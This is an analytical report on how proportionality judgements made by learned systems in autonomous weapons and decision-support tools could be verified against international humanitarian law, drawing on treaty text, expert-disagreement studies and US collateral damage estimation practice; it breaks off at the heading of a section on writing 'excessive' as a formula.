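# Verifying proportionality judgements made by learned systems in autonomous weapons

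## The proportionality rule and the ways a machine could apply it

Under the law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, armed forces may attack a military target even if they expect to kill civilians nearby. The rule of proportionality forbids the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Armed forces must therefore decide before each attack whether the harm would be excessive, and this decision is called the proportionality judgement.

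Commanders and their staffs have made the proportionality judgement themselves. Software now does some of the work that leads up to an attack, and a weapon that picks its own targets would either make part of the judgement or rely on someone who made it beforehand. This creates a need for verification, which means obtaining evidence, before or after use, that a system's judgements meet the legal standard. How hard this is depends on what the rule requires and how much of the judgement the machine makes.

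### The text of the rule

The written proportionality rule is in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and applies mainly to wars between states. Article 51(5)(b) classes an attack as indiscriminate if it "may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life", civilian injuries, damage to civilian property or some mix of these that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching one that fails this test.

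Under Article 57(2)(b), the test still applies after the decision to attack. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, that it enjoys special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Unlike the clause before it, this one does not specify who is responsible. That hardly matters with a crewed aircraft, because the pilot who sees a bus pull up beside the target is the obvious person to break off the attack. It is much less clear to whom the change has to become apparent when a weapon is flying on its own and nobody is watching.

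The test has three parts. One is the expected incidental harm, which is the death or injury of civilians and damage to civilian objects caused by an attack aimed at a military objective. These harms count alone or combined, so a system that forecasts only deaths omits some of the harm the rule covers. Expected harm is a forecast, and the treaty does not specify whether to use the most likely outcome, the average over all outcomes, or a bad outcome with a small probability. Someone has to choose among these for a machine that produces probabilities, whereas a commander who thinks "there may be a family in there" seldom has to.

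The anticipated military advantage is also a forecast, and it is harder to estimate from sensor data because it depends on the attacker's plan and the enemy's next actions. Destroying a rocket launcher that will fire on a town within minutes brings a greater advantage than destroying the same launcher with a broken axle. The words "concrete and direct" exclude vague hopes, such as that enough strikes will eventually wear the enemy down. Every lawful target offers some advantage, because under Article 52(2) an object only counts as a military objective if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a "definite military advantage". A proportionality judgement therefore has to estimate how large the advantage is.

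The Protocol does not define "excessive" by a number or by a rate of exchange between lives and military gain. Whether harm is excessive depends on what the attack achieves, so one death can be excessive where the attack achieves next to nothing, and a larger number may not be where the stakes are very high. *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity* describes civilian lives and military advantage as incommensurable values, and argues for a stricter appraisal where lives are at stake than where only civilian objects are. Under the usual standard, that of the reasonable military commander, the judgement is assessed by what a competent commander acting in good faith could have concluded from the information reasonably available. An investigator can establish afterwards whether 3 people died but cannot establish in the same way whether 3 was too many, which is the main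 reason why checking a machine's proportionality judgement differs from checking, say, its aim.

The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but proportionality still binds them as customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of state practice. The exact wording of the related customary duties is less settled. At a roundtable whose proceedings were published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), one speaker, who stressed that the views were personal and not those of the Israeli armed forces, said that custom clearly requires certain precautions in attack but that states disagree about how far the customary duty matches Article 57. The speaker still used the Protocol as the point of reference because it binds so many armed forces.

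### Distinction, precautions and the war crime

Proportionality is easily confused with related rules, so a test of a machine can measure the wrong thing.

The rule of distinction applies before proportionality. Under Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. An attack aimed at civilians is unlawful however great the military gain. In case of doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house or school is not being used for military action. A machine that mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher has failed at distinction, even if it accurately forecasts how many people near the tractor would die.

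Precautions apply even to attacks that are proportionate. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm and, between objectives offering a similar advantage, pick the one whose attack endangers civilians least. Suppose a commander expects a strike to kill one civilian, and the military advantage clearly justifies that harm. If waiting ten minutes would have let the civilian leave without reducing the military advantage, the strike is proportionate but still unlawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in a report on an expert meeting that incidental harm can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect excessive harm. A system could therefore make every proportionality judgement correctly and still take part in unlawful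 attacks if it was not built to delay a strike when waiting would spare civilians.

The corresponding war crime is narrower than the rule. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, covers a person who intentionally launches an attack knowing that it will cause harm "clearly excessive in relation to the concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated". The differences from the Protocol matter:

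- The harm must be *clearly* excessive, so borderline cases drop out.
- The advantage is the *overall* one, which lets a court count foreseeable gains that arise later or somewhere else. *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity* remarks that "concrete and direct overall" may look like an oxymoron.
- The accused must have known that the attack "will cause" such harm, where the Protocol is satisfied if the attack "may be expected" to cause it.
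- The provision covers international armed conflicts, and the Statute's list of crimes for other armed conflicts has no counterpart to it.

So a state can break the rule without anybody having committed the crime. The crime's knowledge requirement looks especially awkward to apply when a machine forecasts the harm. If the software computed the harm and nobody read the figure, a prosecutor has to prove in some other way that a person had the required knowledge. This report is about verifying the judgement required by the Protocol, which uses the word "excessive" without "clearly" and omits "overall".

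### Kinds of system and degrees of delegation

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its makers show it many examples, such as aerial images labelled "launcher" or "truck", and a training procedure adjusts the software until its outputs fit the labels. Much of the difficulty of verification comes from having no written rule to compare with the law.

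An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This definition follows the working draft of the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The version of 18 December 2025 describes an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group marked this wording as provisional, and states have not agreed on a final definition. Talks continue under a two-year mandate of November 2026, which leaves open whether any instrument will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

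An autonomous weapon does not have to use a learned system. A ship's gun that fires at anything approaching above a certain speed selects and engages targets on its own, but it can run on a few written rules.

A decision-support system gives a human estimates or recommendations for an attack, and the human makes the decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe tools that process large volumes of data and give commanders target recommendations or ranked courses of action. They doubt that the human's decision is as independent as it looks, because the system structures the options before the human sees them and time pressure makes the recommendations hard to check.

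These labels cover only who releases the weapon, so we need a separate scale, with three degrees of delegation, for who judges proportionality.

**The system only estimates the harm** an attack would do to civilians. A human weighs that estimate against the expected military advantage and decides whether to attack. The estimate is a prediction about the physical world, like a forecast of blast radius.

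**The system applies a limit that a human set.** Before the operation, a person decides how much expected harm is acceptable for a type of target. The system forecasts the harm for each target it finds and attacks, or recommends attacking, only if the forecast stays within the limit. A human still judges what is excessive, but does so for a whole class of targets without seeing any of them. A single limit also treats every target in the class as offering the same military advantage, so a launcher about to fire gets the same limit as one with a broken axle.

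Armed forces have used numbers like this before. The United States had a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed approval from a higher level, but had dropped it from its doctrine by 2018. The value was meant to send hard cases up the chain of command. A machine that treats every attack below it as permitted uses it instead as a statement of what the law allows.

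**The system judges what is excessive.** It forecasts the harm, assigns a value to the advantage and compares the two. The system learns the trade-off in training instead of getting it from a human, perhaps from records of past strikes or from scenarios that officers have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and extends it to situations that nobody labelled.

A decision-support system can work at any of these degrees, since it can provide either a casualty estimate or a recommended verdict on excessiveness. An autonomous weapon that only estimated harm would be pointless, because by definition no human intervenes to use the estimate. However, an autonomous weapon can operate without assessing proportionality at all. If a commander confines it to an empty stretch of sea, the commander has judged the whole attack before activation, and the weapon computes nothing about civilians. The commander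 does this through the weapon's operating limits, which are restrictions a human sets before activation on target types, area, duration and number of attacks.

### What is known to be in use

Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 is strongest for decision-support systems. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) describes two Israel Defense Forces systems. Gospel merges data from drones, satellites and other sensors to inform rapid targeting decisions, and Lavender analyses patterns of behaviour to help identify combatants. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines the same forces' reported practice since October 2023 and argues that such systems are increasingly used in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the Pentagon is moving from experiments to wider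 operational use, most recently in Iran. They add that Directive 3000.09, the department's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover decision-support systems.

Finding a target is a different task from estimating who else a strike would kill, and evidence that a system can do one is not evidence that it can do the other. Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch a system that attaches a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm a strike would do to civilians and their property, to each target on a ranked list. In their example, the target is about to move and the only munition within reach has a larger blast radius, so the system updates the estimate to let the commander and a military lawyer weigh the added risk. The system estimates the harm and leaves the proportionality judgement to humans. They offer this as an illustration, not as a description of a system in service.

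Less has been documented about weapons that attack without approval. Trabucco and Larsen, citing a press article from October 2023, say that Ukrainian forces have used the Saker Scout, a drone with learned object recognition, in a fully autonomous mode. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reported in November 2026 that weapons with autonomous capabilities had raised concern in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and that the degree of human oversight varies between systems (*UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

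Neither report establishes what, if anything, these weapons compute about civilians. A drone that recognises a tank and dives on it may not forecast incidental harm at all, in which case either a human judged proportionality before launch or nobody did. There is reasonable evidence that machines help to choose targets, and some evidence that weapons have attacked without human approval. But these reports do not show that any fielded weapon compares a harm forecast with a limit, let alone decides for itself what harm is excessive. Armed forces have reasons to keep such functions secret, so the absence of any mention of them is weak evidence about whether they exist.

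### The launcher beside the house

In a hypothetical case, a commander authorises a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles until it finds a target, to attack rocket launchers for two hours. The commander sets a limit of 2 expected civilian deaths for each launcher. No human intervenes during the two hours.

The weapon finds a launcher standing beside a house. Its learned software produces this forecast:

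| Civilian deaths if it attacks | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.0 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.6 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |

The contributions add up to a mean of 1.5. That is below 2, so the weapon attacks, and 9 civilians die.

Headquarters had a report that displaced families had moved into the house, but nobody passed it to the weapon. With the report, the forecast would have had a mean of 6, three times the limit, and the weapon would not have attacked.

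This is the middle degree of delegation, in which a machine applies a limit set by a human. If the weapon had only supplied an estimate, an officer would have looked at the table and might have asked about the last row or called headquarters. If the weapon had decided for itself what was excessive, there would be only a verdict, with no 2 to compare with the 1.5.

The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on several choices, including the choice to compare the limit with the mean. The most likely outcome was no deaths, but there was a 30% chance of more than 2. The forecast also leaves out injuries and damage to the house. The commander set the limit of 2 before anyone knew which launcher the weapon would find, or whether that launcher had any rockets left.

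The attack clearly satisfies the rule of distinction, because a rocket launcher is a military objective. It may not have satisfied the rule of precautions, because it could have been feasible to get the report to the weapon or to someone able to call off the attack. If that was feasible, the attack might be unlawful even if the proportionality judgement was sound. The case leaves three questions about that judgement.

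We cannot tell from the deaths alone whether the judgement was right, because a forecast that gives 9 deaths one chance in ten allows for what happened. Knowing that the weapon stayed within its limit doesn't help much either, because the limit may have been wrong for this launcher.

Opacity is the inability of a reviewer to find out why a system gave its output. A weapon's log could show the three probabilities and the mean without showing why the software gave a 70% probability that nobody would die. The reason might be that the windows were dark, that houses near launchers in its training data were mostly empty, or something no reviewer would think to look for.

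*What information should a reviewer use to judge the attack?* The information available to the weapon supported an estimate of 1.5 deaths, headquarters' information supported an estimate of 6, and 9 people are now known to have died.

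## The standard a judgement is checked against

Anyone can check that the weapon in the launcher case stayed within its limit of 2 expected deaths. To decide whether that limit was acceptable, a reviewer needs a standard from outside the weapon. The legal standard is what a reasonable military commander would have judged.

### The reasonable military commander

The phrase does not occur in the treaty. Its modern use owes much to the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the United Nations court for crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars. In 2003 an ICTY trial chamber convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at Sarajevo. The case mostly concerned deliberate attacks on civilians, but the judges also formulated a test of proportionality: whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making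 reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. One of the incidents was the shelling of a football match in the suburb of Dobrinja. Soldiers were in the crowd, but the judges held that an attack on about 200 people, including many children, would clearly have been expected to cause excessive harm.

In 2000, a committee advising the ICTY prosecutor reported on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. Its report listed questions that the proportionality rule leaves open: how much weight to give military advantage and civilian harm, what to count on each side, over what time and area to count it, and how much danger attackers must accept to spare civilians. The committee thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would choose the same weights, and it doubted that commanders from different armed forces would always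 agree in close cases. It said the weights should be those of the reasonable military commander, and it expected such commanders to agree in many cases that harm was clearly disproportionate.

The ICRC's Commentary on the Additional Protocols accepts that the proportionality rule leaves a "fairly broad margin of judgement", and tells commanders to use "common sense and good faith". This covers both whether commanders honestly believe their conclusions and whether those conclusions are sound. Wright, in *'Excessive' ambiguity*, finds scholars split between a subjective test, an objective test and a mixture of the two, and thinks that nobody can define excessiveness in general terms. Henderson and Reece (2018), in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, call the standard "objective but qualified". It is objective because a commander's conclusion must fit what a reasonable commander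 would have concluded in similar circumstances, so honest belief is not enough. It is qualified because the reasonable commander is assumed to have a commander's training and experience, and only the information reasonably available at the time.

Suppose two competent, honest officers have read the same reports and are each deciding whether to strike a launcher that is about to fire on a town. One would accept up to 3 expected civilian deaths and the other up to 8. Under the standard, a conclusion is acceptable if a competent commander *could* have reached it, and both of these may well qualify. The standard therefore allows a range of answers without precise limits.

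The word "could" can make a standard stricter or more permissive, depending on where it appears. Read literally, the Galić test is failed if a reasonable person could have expected the attack to cause excessive harm. On the usual reading of the reasonable military commander standard, an attack passes if a competent commander could have found the expected harm acceptable. The two standards agree in clear cases, but when competent commanders would disagree, an attack fails the first and passes the second. The broad margin in the ICRC's Commentary favours the second. Anyone who collects expert answers to test a machine has to tell the experts which standard to apply, because the answer in every disputed case depends on it.

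The experts also need to know which harms to count. Henderson and Reece ask whether a proportionality judgement should include reverberating effects, which are harms expected only in the long term, such as illness caused when a strike on a power station stops the water pumps. Two experts who value lives and military advantage identically will still disagree if only one counts the illness.

### How far experts disagree

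*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how reliably experts apply the rule in an experiment with 1,483 participants: 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) had already set out the method and results in Hebrew.

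Everyone read two scenarios in random order. One described an attack on the enemy's main headquarters and the other an attack on a relatively small air base. Both stated that no less harmful way of gaining the same advantage existed, which kept the question of necessity out of the answers. Participants first said whether the target was legitimate. Those who said yes then had four options:

- allow the attack only if it put no civilian life at risk
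- allow it at almost any cost in civilian lives
- allow it up to a number of civilian deaths, which they filled in
- say that they could not give a reasoned answer.

For simplicity, the researchers told participants to ignore injuries and damage to infrastructure, so the answers cover only part of incidental harm.

The academics and officers understood the general idea of the rule. They chose the two extreme options less often than the public did and more often named a number, but their numbers varied enormously.

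| Group | Headquarters: median limit | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median limit | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 deaths | 50 to 500 | 50 deaths | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 deaths | 30 to 200 | 50 deaths | 20 to 100 |
| American public | 47.5 deaths | 10 to 100 | 40 deaths | 12 to 100 |

These figures cover only the people who named a number. Among the academics, the 40th and 60th percentiles for the headquarters were 100 deaths apart, so even people near the middle disagreed widely. A few very large answers pulled the academics' mean up to 2,027. The officers' median was the same for both targets, but when the researchers compared each officer's two answers, officers on average allowed more deaths for the headquarters. The academics also allowed more for the headquarters on average, while the public showed no reliable difference.

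Statman and colleagues also looked for subgroups that agreed better. Academic discipline and combat experience made no real difference, but American academics and officers set higher limits than their non-American counterparts and disagreed more among themselves. The researchers proposed a rough threshold for acceptable agreement: the range of the middle half of the answers, divided by the median, should be no more than 1. None of the four expert subgroups met it. The lowest ratio was 1.15, for non-American academics judging the headquarters, and the highest was 5.43, for American officers judging the same target. *IHL's Reasonable Military Commander Standard and Culture* argues for open discussion of such cultural influence in the law, despite the danger of sliding into relativism.

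The experiment also varied details that should not affect the answer. Before considering what limit to set, some participants read that the attack might kill 30 civilians. This figure influenced the academics and the public, and the order of the scenarios also influenced the academics. The researchers found no significant effect of either on the officers.

They conclude that civilians cannot rely on the rule for protection even when the warring parties try to obey it. They also think the disagreement makes experts less reliable judges of past attacks. Sulitzeanu-Kenan says in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that the team had hoped experts would supply the coefficient that turns military value into a permitted number of deaths, but that the experts couldn't. He and Statman would still keep the rule because experts agree in extreme cases. They suggest that its drafters may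 have had only those cases in mind, and they think courts would rarely be justified in convicting anyone of breaking it.

In a philosophical follow-up, *In Bello Proportionality*, de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2022) doubt that experts can give practical guidance. They turn to virtue ethics, which is hard to apply to a machine because it starts from the character of the person who decides.

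An earlier experiment found large differences with simpler questions too, so the difficulty of producing numbers from nothing is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) gave 331 practising lawyers and legal academics one of 16 versions of a plan for a targeted killing, which combined four levels of importance of the goal with four levels of harm to rights. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019), the experts approved more readily when the goal was more important or the harm was smaller, as they should. But their approval also varied with their politics. The probability of judging a plan proportionate was 90.9% for "hawks", 78.1% for "centrists" and 52.1% for "doves". If those averages held for a single plan, a hawk and a dove would agree on it about 52%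 of the time, compared with 50% if both answered at random.

Kremnitzer, in a reply to Statman and colleagues, attributes part of the disagreement to the vagueness of the rule, part to conflicting moral intuitions, and part to different estimates of the military advantage. The last is a weakness of the experiment, because readers of a short scenario have to guess what destroying the headquarters would achieve. Two officers with the same values could name different limits if they guessed differently. A fuller briefing would probably bring the answers closer together, though we don't know by how much.

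One advantage of the open-ended question is that officers answer it with a number of deaths, the same form as the commander's limit in the launcher case. For the same headquarters, an officer at the 25th percentile of answers would set the weapon's limit at 30 deaths, and one at the 75th percentile would set it at 200.

### What disagreement does to a test score

Suppose a developer asks two experts for yes-or-no answers on a list of attacks, and they agree on 68% of them. Assume that every attack has a true answer, that each expert finds it with the same probability *p*, and that their mistakes are independent. The experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

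*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.68.

This gives *p* = 0.8, because 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. (The other solution, 0.2, describes experts who are usually wrong.)

Now the developer scores a system against one expert's answers. A perfect system scores only 80%, because the expert is wrong about the other 20% of attacks. If the system finds the true answer with probability *q*, and its mistakes are independent of the expert's, its expected score is

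0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q*.

A system that is right 90% of the time scores 74% and a perfect system scores 80%, so the test shows a gap of six percentage points when the real gap is ten. A score of 95% on a long list should worry the developer, because a system must have learned to reproduce this expert's mistakes to score that high.

On the same assumptions, the majority view of three experts is right 89.6% of the time, and that of five experts is right 94.2% of the time. Adding experts helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes, as people with the same training may well do. The national differences in the experiment suggest that a panel of officers from one country would share some leanings.

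The assumption that matters most is that a true answer exists. Experts can also agree 68% of the time without one:

| Why two experts agree on 68% of attacks | Best expected match with one expert's answers |
|---|---|
| Every attack has a true answer, and each expert finds it 80% of the time | 80% |
| No attack has a true answer, and on each attack 80% of experts take the same side | 80% |
| All experts agree on 36% of attacks, and split evenly on the other 64% | 68% |

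If there is no true answer, a system can score 80% by always giving the majority's answer, but that does not make the majority right. If the experts split evenly on 64% of attacks, no system can be expected to match one expert on those attacks more than half the time.

A developer could detect the even splits by asking many experts about every attack. But an 80–20 split could mean either that one expert in five is mistaken or that the profession holds two defensible views, and asking more experts would not show which, because both would produce the same answers.

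The headquarters scenario suggests how agreement varies with the size of the harm. Among the academics who named a number, about three quarters would allow an attack expected to kill 50 civilians, half would allow 125, and a quarter would allow 500. Two of them chosen at random would therefore agree about 63% of the time at 50 or 500 deaths, and 50% of the time at 125. They would almost always agree only if the expected harm was far outside that range. This pattern fits a mixture of clear and disputed cases better than it fits experts who are 80% accurate on every case. A benchmark's ceiling therefore depends on how many disputed cases its makers include.

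### Verification without an agreed answer

A sceptic could argue that nobody can verify a proportionality judgement, because the standard depends on what competent commanders could conclude and they disagree, which leaves nothing to compare the system's judgement with.

I think the sceptic is right about many attacks but wrong about the conclusion. People can disagree about some attacks and still agree about others, and they can find mistakes without knowing the right answer.

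**Clear cases.** Experts agree when the harm is tiny or enormous compared with the advantage. A system fails if it would destroy a full apartment block to kill one sentry. It also fails if a one-in-a-million chance of killing a passer-by would stop it from attacking a launcher about to fire on a town. Testers can collect such cases and count the errors, but they learn little about how the system judges cases between these extremes, where Statman and colleagues say that most attacks fall. Two systems might pass all the same clear cases even if one had a limit of 30 deaths for the headquarters and the other a limit of 400.

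**Consistency between like cases.** Testers can change one fact and see whether the judgement moves in the right direction. If the expected deaths rise from 3 to 6 and the advantage stays the same, a system that refused the attack at 3 must not allow it at 6. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the order in which the system receives the same two reports, should not change the judgement. The Statman experiment used this method on humans. It measured their sensitivity to military value and their resistance to irrelevant details without assuming how many deaths were acceptable.

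A system can pass consistency tests and still be wrong. If a system sets a sensible limit on harm for every target and all those limits are multiplied by ten, it will still allow more harm for more valuable targets, and its judgements still won't depend on the order of the reports. It will therefore pass every consistency test that the original passed. Testers also have to decide which differences are legally relevant, which is sometimes itself in dispute.

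**Panel ranges.** A panel of experts can name limits for a target, and testers can then reject systems whose limits fall outside the panel's range. This would catch the tenfold error if the range is narrow enough. It also fits the legal standard better than a single label does, because the standard allows a range. But somebody has to choose the panel and decide where its range ends. If testers use the middle half of each panel's answers, a limit of 300 deaths for the headquarters passes with the academics (50 to 500) and fails with the officers (30 to 200). The share of a panel that would accept a limit also doesn't determine whether that limit is lawful.

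These checks can expose a system that is extremely permissive, erratic or out of line with a particular profession. They can't identify which point inside the range is correct, and a system could pass all of them while always choosing the most permissive limit the panel tolerates. If the law allows a range, some of this limitation is not a failure of verification, because there is no further legal fact to find. But the edges of the range matter legally, and the experts disagree about those too.

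Amichai Cohen, a law professor who also replied to Statman and colleagues, would move the question away from numbers. In his view, the rule protects civilians mainly by making armed forces take care: they must gather intelligence, plan to reduce harm, give warnings where possible, leave the decision to whoever knows most about the likely effects, and investigate afterwards. Reviewers can check much of this. However, most of these duties fall under the rule on precautions, and an attacker who follows all of them must still decide whether the remaining harm is excessive. A machine could follow a good process, receiving every available report, and still make the terrible judgement that destroying a truck justifies 500 deaths.

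### Should a "reasonable machine" meet a stricter standard?

*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) contrasts the wide margin the reasonable commander standard gives people with the precise parameters software needs. Vestner expects AI to make parts of the law more objective. This might make judgements easier to check, but people may still disagree about the parameters. Entering a limit of 100, for example, makes the system's rule clear but doesn't show that 100 is the right limit.

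There is a good argument for holding machines to the same standard as commanders. The treaty protects civilians from excessive harm whatever weapon the attacker uses, and has no separate rule for software. A stricter standard could backfire if it led armed forces to replace a system with people who forecast harm less accurately. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan also point out that holding back whenever the judgement is doubtful may leave the attacker's own civilians exposed to enemy attacks.

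However, some of the reasons for giving commanders latitude do not apply to learned systems. Commanders often decide under pressure with little time, whereas the people who set a machine's limit can usually do so weeks beforehand, with legal advice. Software also has no honest beliefs, so a reviewer can assess only the good faith of the people who built and activated it, and their honesty is not evidence that its judgements are sound.

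I think scale is the best reason to be stricter. An armed force with 100 commanders probably has some who would accept 30 deaths for the headquarters and some who would accept 200. If it installs one system with a limit of 200 in 100 weapons, every weapon applies the permissive limit. Each attack might be defensible on its own, but the force would cause much more civilian harm than with its usual mix of commanders.

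A stricter standard for machines could mean several things, some easier to justify than others. Demanding better forecasts of harm from a machine than from a commander seems reasonable, because testers can compare forecasts with what happens. Tolerating very few errors in clear cases also seems reasonable, because competent people agree about those cases. A stricter trade-off between lives and military advantage is harder to defend as a reading of existing law, because experts have not agreed on what trade-off the law ordinarily requires. States could still adopt a stricter one as policy. Kremnitzer proposes that, in all attacks, the realistic military advantage must significantly outweigh the expected civilian harm. A state unwilling to hold its commanders to that rule could apply it to its machines first, or set the machines' limits near the cautious end of what its officers would accept.

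## Which parts of the judgement can be computed

To apply any limit, a weapon needs a forecast of the harm, and somebody must first decide what the target is worth. Zając (2023), a philosopher who treats proportionality as an ethical principle but starts from its legal wording, argues that different people can share the work without making the result worse, with one estimating the harm, another assessing the advantage and another deciding whether the harm is excessive. Commanders already rely on analysts' casualty estimates, and lawyers who cannot calculate a blast radius still debate whether attacks were excessive.

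If he is right, a machine could do one part and people could do the others. A reviewer could also check each part separately, although different evidence would show an error in each.

| Part | What would show a mistake | What stays unknown after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Over many attacks, casualties differ from the forecasts | Deaths that nobody records or that come much later |
| Advantage | The target was already useless, or the plan did not depend on it | What the enemy would have done with the target |
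| Excessiveness | No competent commander would accept the verdict | Which answer is right when competent commanders disagree |

### Estimating the harm

The part of the judgement that can be computed is mostly physics and counting people. Zając notes that even writers sceptical of autonomous weapons accept that software can do a basic version of it. Mistakes in this part are also the easiest to see, because reviewers can compare a long run of forecasts with the actual casualties.

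The United States has a standard procedure called collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) requires commanders to apply it when they evaluate proportionality, and sets out five levels of analysis. In outline, they work like this:

1. The initial analysis looks for civilian people and objects close enough to the target to be at risk.
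2. A general analysis asks whether precision-guided weapons would keep the effects away from them.
3. The weaponeering analysis repeats the check for the specific weapon that planners would use.
4. The refined analysis looks at ways to reduce the effects on the surroundings, such as a different fuse or direction of approach.
5. The casualty analysis estimates how many civilians the attack would still harm.

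An analyst who finds nothing civilian within reach of the weapon can stop early. That reach comes from tables of the "collateral effects radius", which military weapons specialists compile for each munition. For the fifth level, analysts also need a population density table and a casualty factor for the type of weapon. Suppose a bomb would hit a house with 200 square metres of floor space, the table gives 4 people per 100 square metres at night, and the casualty factor is 0.5. The estimate is 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 4 casualties. If the daytime density is 1 person per 100 square metres, the estimate for the same bomb at noon is 1 casualty.

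A density table gives the number of people expected in a typical house, so it misses displaced families who moved into this one last week, which is the mistake in the launcher case. Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told the trade newspaper Defense Daily that his team used old census figures, which biased the estimates from the start. A learned system could replace the table with a forecast for a particular house on a particular night, perhaps from phone data or drone video. That might be much more accurate, but an analyst couldn't look up why a network predicts an empty house the way they can look up a density in a table.

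A bad estimate can make the judgement wrong even when nobody disputes the values behind it, such as how much a target is worth. On 17 March 2017 a US aircraft bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building in western Mosul. The bomb killed them and set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were in the building. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

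The estimate also depends on which harms the method includes. The US instruction assigns some of the less direct harms to specialists. The Naval Oceanographic Office estimates casualties from breached dams, and a medical intelligence centre assesses the health risks from released chemicals. Zając would also count people who die because a damaged power station leaves them unable to call an ambulance. He suggests loading the locations of such installations into the weapon beforehand, along with restrictions on attacking near them.

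### The casualty cut-off values

For some years, US forces paired these estimates with cut-off values. Adams (2017) describes these values as limits on how many casualties per strike a decision maker had authority to accept.

Peter Gersten, a retired air force colonel who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that the numbers had a less orderly origin. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because the four people around him might have been civilians, and Omar drove away. According to Gersten, US Central Command held a conference some months later to agree on numbers in advance. A commander with a value of 6 who saw four people could then attack, and the lawyers would have to stand down.

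The limit was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. It also varied with the target. Gersten put it at 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. When he needed a higher limit, he would phone General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, and ask for 15, for example. Gersten says Austin always told him to do what he thought best.

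This is one officer's recollection, but it fits badly with the idea that a cut-off value only refers hard cases to a superior for a second opinion. In the first story, the number serves as permission to attack. In the second, the request goes up and the decision comes straight back. The numbers may still have restrained commanders. Chris Woods, who directed the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower values led to less civilian harm. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thought the numbers at least forced a conversation about casualties.

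A spokesman said the Pentagon dropped the values in 2018 because it had not found them "either effective or useful". It kept the estimation method, and a Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus from August 2026 still lists the casualty worksheet and the effects-radius tables among its training materials.

### Assessing the military advantage

If the weapon destroys the launcher, a reviewer checking the advantage would want to know how many rockets the launcher would otherwise have fired, but nobody can observe that. The reviewer can check some facts behind the assessment, such as whether the launcher was loaded or could still move. Comparing towns where an army destroyed launchers with towns where it did not would help only a little, because commanders attack the most dangerous launchers first.

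The advantage also depends on the attacker's plan. Zając gives the example of a tank that blocks a road. Destroying the tank matters a great deal if an offensive is about to use that road, but it may matter very little if the commander has chosen another route. The tank looks the same from the air either way, so a system trained only on images, however many, cannot tell the two cases apart.

Some lawyers conclude that the commander's own view of the advantage must be decisive. Zając disagrees, at least as a matter of ethics, because a commander can be plainly wrong about what a position is worth. Zając would apply the reasonable commander standard here too. Reviewers can therefore reject absurd claims about advantage, but they can't check the rest against an outcome.

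He also points out that soldiers at the front seldom work out how one action serves the whole campaign. A crew destroys a tank because the tank might kill them, or because the side that loses more tanks will eventually lose. At this level the advantage is mostly enemy losses, ground gained and the safety of nearby troops. A weapon that attacks individual vehicles needs an estimate of these things, which is a much smaller task than judging a campaign.

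### Writing "excessive" as a formula

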